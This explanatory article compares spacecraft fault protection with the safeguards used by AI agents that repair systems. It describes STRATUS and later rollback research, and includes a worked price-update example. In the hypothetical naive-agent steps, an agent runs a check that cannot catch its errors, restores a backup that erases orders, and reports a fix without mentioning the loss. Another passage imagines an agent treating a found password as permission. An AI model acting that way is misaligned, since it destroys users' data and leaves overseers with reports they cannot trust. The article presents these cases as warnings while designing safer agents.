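IMAGE's power switch probably cut off the radio while still indicating that it was on. NASA's software engineering handbook says faults should be announced in time for the right response. JPL wants enough data to reconstruct the whole sequence afterwards, including which monitors and responses ran, when they ran and, ideally, the measurement that triggered each one. The response must not overwrite this data. JPL also wants telemetry from disabled monitors, so that people can see what they would have reported.

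The software that runs an agent's commands should write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. Each entry should record the error, the command, the result and how to undo it. The model can add an explanation, but people need a record that doesn't depend on the model. The agent's report to the user should start with any remaining faults and any obstacles it worked around, even if the task succeeded.

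### An agent that undoes its failed repairs

STRATUS, a system built by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), uses several of these rules. It repairs cloud services, which are programs spread across many computers in data centres. It has separate agents to detect a fault, diagnose it, repair it and undo a failed repair. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read data, and only one agent at a time may change anything.

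Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the service and gives it a severity score:

severity = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the w's are weights. A complete outage has infinite severity. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS measures the severity again. If it has risen, STRATUS undoes the commands in reverse order. Otherwise it keeps the repair, and if the fault remains, it can try another, up to nine retries.

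In one of the paper's examples, a repair raises the severity score from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes it and the score returns to 15. Another repair first raises the score from 15 to 22 but then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps it. If every undo works perfectly, no repair can leave the service with a higher severity score than the original fault did.

STRATUS keeps its actions reversible by refusing any command it can't undo, or by changing the command so that it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It treats a repair as successful only if the original alert has cleared, users' requests succeed, and the components are healthy, because any one of these checks can miss something.

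Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark, using OpenAI's GPT-4o model. They also ran two reduced versions of STRATUS.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 1.2 minutes |
| Retries without undoing | 3 of 13 | 20.4 minutes |
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 | 13.5 minutes |

When the agent retried from the state a failed repair had left behind, it solved only one more problem than it did without retrying. When it undid the failed repair first, it solved six more and took less time. The sample is only 13 problems, but this is the most direct evidence that undoing failed repairs helps an agent. The best competing agent solved six of the 13.

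On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems (50%), while the benchmark's own agent solved 9.2%. This result is weaker than it looks, because in eight of the problems, restarting the affected component removed the fault. That worked only because the test software no longer recognised the restarted component. A restart would not clear a lasting fault like Spirit's.

STRATUS's guarantee is also limited. The severity score can rise during a repair, and customers may notice even if STRATUS later undoes the damage. The score counts alerts, guarantees and machines, so it might not rise if a repair silently corrupted customer records. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult for changes inside an application or in outside services, and that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

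### Later tests and wider rollback

Several members of the STRATUS team helped build a harder test, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026). Its 90 problems include hardware faults, several faults at once, and harmless disturbances that could distract an agent. The paper compared STRATUS, running on newer models, with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. They repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the problems, depending on the agent and model. When several faults occurred together, the agents tended to find only part of the cause. JPL's standard assumption that faults come one at a time would therefore be risky for agents too.

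STRATUS mainly restores the settings and components of a cloud service. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends rollback to an agent's files, its running programs and the outside services it uses. Planarian saves copies of the files and programs. Outside services may not provide copies of their data, so Planarian records an action that would reverse each change. For a database, it stores the old values in the same operation that overwrites them.

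Restoring everything together prevents mismatches. For example, if an agent corrects database records and writes a report listing the corrections, restoring only the agent's files removes the report but leaves the corrections in place. Guo and colleagues found that Planarian increased the time for administration tasks by 1% to 3%. Their largest improvement, a score 15 times higher, came from a platform game, where going back to try again is especially useful.

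After a rollback, the agent's record may still list a file that no longer exists or a setting that has gone back to its old value. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore separates facts about the abandoned attempt from lessons that still hold. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's record along with its surroundings, and keeps a separate memory of failed attempts.

The decision to undo a change doesn't need a language model. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a controller outside the model that saves the state before a risky change and monitors the service for several seconds afterward. If performance drops, the controller reverses the change and reports to the agent which measurement triggered the reversal. This design closely resembles spacecraft fault protection, with a fixed monitor and a fixed response. Because the controller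 monitors the service so briefly, it would miss damage that appears an hour later.

Rollback cannot undo some effects. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers money and whose software then restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent tries again with a new reference number, so the bank treats the retry as a second payment. None of the 12 agent frameworks in the study guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

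Rollback is also still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that keep information over long periods, found some form of it in only 27 of 435 works. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, and that only one study covers agent applications in live use.

### A price update that fails halfway

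An example with invented numbers shows how the rules work together. An online shop asks an agent to raise the prices of 10,000 products by 10%. The agent could make all the changes in a single database transaction, so that a failure would cancel them all, but this might block other users for too long. It therefore updates the products in 20 batches of 500. Batch 13 times out without a reply.

A naive agent might make matters worse in four steps:

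1. It assumes the update failed and runs the whole thing again. But the first 13 batches had succeeded, and only the last reply went missing. The prices of 6,500 products therefore rise twice, by 21% in total, because 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.
2. It checks that every product's price has changed today. They all have, so the test passes.
3. A customer complains about a price. The agent finds the error and restores last night's backup of the whole database, which also erases today's orders.
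4. It reports that it has corrected a pricing error. The prices are back where they started, but nobody knows that the orders are gone.

An agent that follows the rules first saves every old price in a separate table, then uses a copy to test that it can restore them. Its command sets each price to the saved price times 1.1, so running the command twice has the same effect as running it once.

When batch 13 times out, the agent marks the batch as unknown and stops making changes. Stopping here is safe, unlike stopping halfway through a money transfer, because every product still has a usable price, whether old or new.

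The agent then compares the live prices with the saved ones. It finds 6,488 products at the new price, 3,500 at the old price, and 12 in the finished batches at some other price, so batch 13 must have gone through. If those 12 products had matched too, the agent could have continued from batch 14 without asking, with a limit of two attempts per batch.

But the database's own log shows that a staff member changed those 12 prices during the update. The agent can't tell whether the shop wants to keep the staff member's prices, and restoring the saved prices would erase them. So it stops and reports that 13 batches are complete and seven have not started. It lists the 12 products and asks whether to leave them alone and continue or to restore all the old prices. It also promises to change nothing until someone answers.

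Four minutes later, the shop's manager replies that the 12 products are on sale and tells the agent to continue. The agent finishes the other batches, skipping any product whose price has changed since it saved the old prices. It then counts 9,988 products at the new price and 12 at the sale price. Its report includes the timeout, the pause, the 12 exceptions and instructions for undoing the update.

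Even this agent can't undo everything. If the shop later decides the increase was a mistake, restoring the old prices won't refund customers who paid the higher ones.

### Where the comparison fails

Because agents improvise, engineers can't test every repair in advance. An agent that chooses among 30 commands at each of 20 steps has about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible repairs. Engineers have to concentrate on testing the things that limit every repair, such as permissions, the undo function and the retry counter.

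Improvising may also let an agent diagnose and repair a fault that its designers never considered. Such faults are hard to rule out because, according to NASA's handbook, nobody can know whether they have identified every way a moderately complex system can fail. JPL is studying onboard diagnosis as a way to handle faults in flight, which may make spacecraft more like agents.

An AI agent can often get an answer from a person in seconds, which is its largest difference from a spacecraft. Under a rule like JPL's for onboard responses, an agent could make an unapproved repair only if serious damage would occur before a person could answer, so far fewer repairs would qualify than on a spacecraft.

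The value of asking depends on the cost of waiting. Let q be the chance that the agent's repair is wrong, L the working time that a wrong repair would waste, and t the time a person takes to answer. If waiting costs as much per minute as the wasted work, and the person answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when

qL > t

If the agent faces a 5% chance of wasting eight hours, it should be willing to wait up to 24 minutes. During an outage in which each minute of delay does ten times as much harm, the limit falls to 2.4 minutes. An agent working at night may have no one who can answer that quickly, so it needs a safe way to wait.

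People's attention is also limited, and someone who gets hundreds of requests a day may start approving them without reading them. Dai and colleagues therefore adjust how often their system requests help based on how busy the people on call are and how important the service is.

Checking is often harder for agents than for spacecraft. A spacecraft can compare two different kinds of sensor, but an agent's monitor may be another copy of the same model reading the same text. Suppose an agent and its monitor each miss 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If the monitor misses half of the errors the agent misses, 10% get past both. A simple program that counts database rows doesn't depend on the model, so it can be a better check than a very capable second model.

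Spacecraft also offer little guidance about authority, because fault protection can send only the commands engineers gave it, to equipment that belongs to the mission. An agent may find a working password and treat it as permission. Its repair could then satisfy all eight rules, with a confirmed fault, a tested undo and a full report, and still change something that belongs to somebody else. So agents need one more rule. A system outside the model must decide what each agent may change, and finding a login must not extend that authority.

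Agents have an advantage over spacecraft because software can often copy an agent's whole working environment, try a repair on the copy and discard the copy if the repair fails. Planarian can run several such copies in parallel. Nobody can copy a spacecraft in flight or put back the fuel it has burned. An agent with this option has much less reason to experiment on a live system.

### Do more safeguards add more ways to fail?

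Each rule adds something that can break. A monitor can raise a false alarm, an undo function can restore the wrong data, and a retry counter can stop a repair that was about to work. Fault protection caused healthy spacecraft to fail in this way, so this is a serious objection to the rules. NASA responds by weighing the benefit of each safeguard separately, and a company can do the same for an agent.

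Suppose an agent makes 100 repairs a month and five of them do harm. An automatic undo reverses four of the five, but also reverses two good repairs. Each harmful repair left in place would waste 20 hours of work, and redoing a good one takes one hour, so the undo saves 80 hours and wastes two. If one undo in 50 corrupts data, wasting 200 hours, the six undos waste an expected 24 hours more. The safeguard still saves a net 54 hours a month. But if a harmful repair wasted only five hours, the safeguard would save 20 hours and waste 26, and the company would be better off without it.

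Safeguards that remove an ability are usually safer than ones that add an automatic action. If an agent's login doesn't have permission to delete databases, a false alarm can't cause a deletion through that login, though a person will have to handle the rare repair that needs one. Where an automatic action is necessary, it should be simpler than the system it protects. STRATUS's undo agent currently reverses recorded changes in order, starting with the latest. Chen and colleagues are exploring a version in which a language model chooses which changes to undo. That could preserve the useful parts of a failed repair, but it would also expose the undo agent to the kind of error it is meant to correct.
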